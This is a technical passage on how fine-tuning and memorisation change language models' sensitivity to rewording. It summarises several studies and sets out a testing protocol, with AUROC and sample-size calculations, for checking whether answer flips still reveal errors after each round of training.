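Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model depend more on wording without lowering its test score. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 75.6 percent after three passes through the data and 76.4 percent after ten. But its perplexity on the reference solutions was 4.5 times as high after ten passes as after three, meaning that it now assigned very low probability to valid solutions that differed from its own.

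They then added a harmless opening to each prompt, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Averaged over four such openings, accuracy was 74.1 percent after three training passes and 72.4 percent after ten. The longer training increased the drop in accuracy caused by the openings from 1.5 to 4 points. On six other sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from 60.2 to 58.1 percent.

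These differences are small and come from one pair of checkpoints, and the model with more training did about as well or better on two of the six sets. Still, a developer choosing by GSM8K accuracy alone would have picked the less robust version. The training used only verified answers. The same narrowing could occur around wrong answers when a model trains repeatedly on its own majority answers, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test this.

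### Memorised facts can become robust

Failure on a new phrasing doesn't prove that a model can use a fact only in the form it memorised. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained models on invented facts in which a meaningless marker, [X], replaced the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered only 36 percent of ordinary questions about these facts correctly. One further pass on half of the facts, using a single normal prompt similar to "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", raised its accuracy on ordinary questions in new wordings to 76 percent. These included questions about the other half of the facts.

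More memorisation improved results on new wordings. In a test with 100 invented facts about authors, models given three, six and ten passes of rote learning scored 35, 89 and 98 percent on them after the same brief second stage. Even a second stage with one fact and one prompt, repeated eight times, gave about 75 percent. Prompts about unrelated relations hardly made the stored name more likely, so the models weren't just producing it whenever the person came up. Wu and colleagues found similar improvements in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

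So memorisation in the onion example may be a stage in training rather than a fixed property of the model. A developer who finds that a model fails on new phrasings could try a little training on varied prompts before concluding that the knowledge is missing. But all these facts were fictional, and the procedure doesn't depend on whether a fact is true. If a model has memorised something false, the same brief training could presumably make it repeat the error under every wording, so that rewording the prompt would no longer expose it.

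An experiment that changes only the amount of memorisation could show whether memorisation itself makes models fragile. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, came close to this. They mixed the usual training loss with a version computed at a low temperature, which rewards the model for being more certain of its training text:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharpened}}$$

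They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and kept the data and all other settings the same. In all 30 combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose on questions they had planted in the training data but changed by at most 0.7 points on the others.

The effect of stronger memorisation on robustness was unclear. When Zhang and Emami altered the inputs of a sentence-completion test, a score that combined normal and altered inputs was 0.293 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.308 at $\alpha = 0.4$, a difference within the variation between training runs. Stronger memorisation made resampled texts more alike, raising their average word overlap from 0.37 to 0.53. This could make resampling less effective at finding errors, even if sensitivity to wording stays the same.

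### Testing a model after each round of training

To separate robustness from memorisation, a developer can combine the tests above, because no single result is enough. Before training, the developer sets aside some questions with verified answers and never trains on them. Each question needs a few rewordings from a source that did not help write the training templates, because a model that is stable on held-out templates by the same writers is often unstable on other people's phrasing. People are the safest source. A different model is cheaper, but someone should check that its rewordings keep the original meaning.

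Each question also needs at least one edit that changes the correct answer, preferably by altering a condition as well as a number. These edits take a lot of work to write. In *MemoReason*, an AI system drafted the questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them.

After every round, the developer uses greedy decoding to test the model on the questions in the trained templates, the new rewordings and the edited versions. The pattern of changes narrows down the possible explanations.

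| Trained templates | New rewordings | Edited questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few flips | Few flips | Answer changes | The model uses the meaning of the question, rightly or wrongly |
| Few flips | Many flips | Answer changes | Training produced stability only on familiar phrasings |
| Few flips | Few flips | Answer stays the same | The model has stored answers or ignores part of the question |
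| Many flips | Many flips | Answer changes | The model is unsure, and may be guessing |

The developer then uses the verified answers to check whether flips still point to errors, computing the AUROC of the flips once for the trained templates and once for the new rewordings. If accuracy rises and both AUROCs hold steady, the model has improved and a reviewer can still use its flips to find errors. If accuracy stays level while both fall towards 0.5, training has probably made errors as stable as right answers. If accuracy rises while both fall, training may have corrected many of the unstable errors. If only the AUROC for the trained templates falls, flips have become less useful for finding errors under those templates, but a reviewer can still find some of the errors by using other wordings.

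### What 200 verified answers can show

Take the earlier case of 200 verified questions and a model that is 80 percent accurate, with half of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones flipping. The standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} = 0.028$$

so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 5.5 points in either direction. The flip rates are less certain because they come from smaller groups. The interval runs from about 35 to 65 percent for the 40 wrong answers and from about 5 to 15 percent for the 160 right ones.

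When a tester records only whether an answer flipped, and gives half credit for ties, the AUROC depends on just these two rates. With $f_w$ for the flip rate of the $n_w$ wrong answers and $f_r$ for that of the $n_r$ right ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + f_w - f_r}{2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f_w(1-f_w)}{n_w} + \frac{f_r(1-f_r)}{n_r}}$$

Here the AUROC is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.041, which gives an interval from 0.62 to 0.78. If training reduces the flip rate of the wrong answers to 10 percent, the AUROC falls to 0.50 with a standard error of 0.027. If we treat the two measurements as independent, the difference of 0.20 is about four times its standard error, so 200 questions are enough to detect a complete loss of the signal.

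They aren't enough to detect a gradual fall. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 is smaller than its own standard error of about 0.06, and only falls of more than about 0.11 would stand out. Using the same questions in every round helps somewhat, because part of the sampling error then affects both measurements equally. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the standard error.

The precision of the AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. If the model is 95 percent accurate, 200 questions contain only ten errors. With the same flip rates, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.08, and the interval around 0.70 runs from 0.54 to 0.86. To have 40 errors again, the developer would need 800 verified questions.

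Testing after every round also creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, so a single low value is a reason to test again with new questions. A developer who uses the sample to decide which round to keep needs a second sample for the final estimate, because the first estimate for the chosen round will tend to be too favourable.
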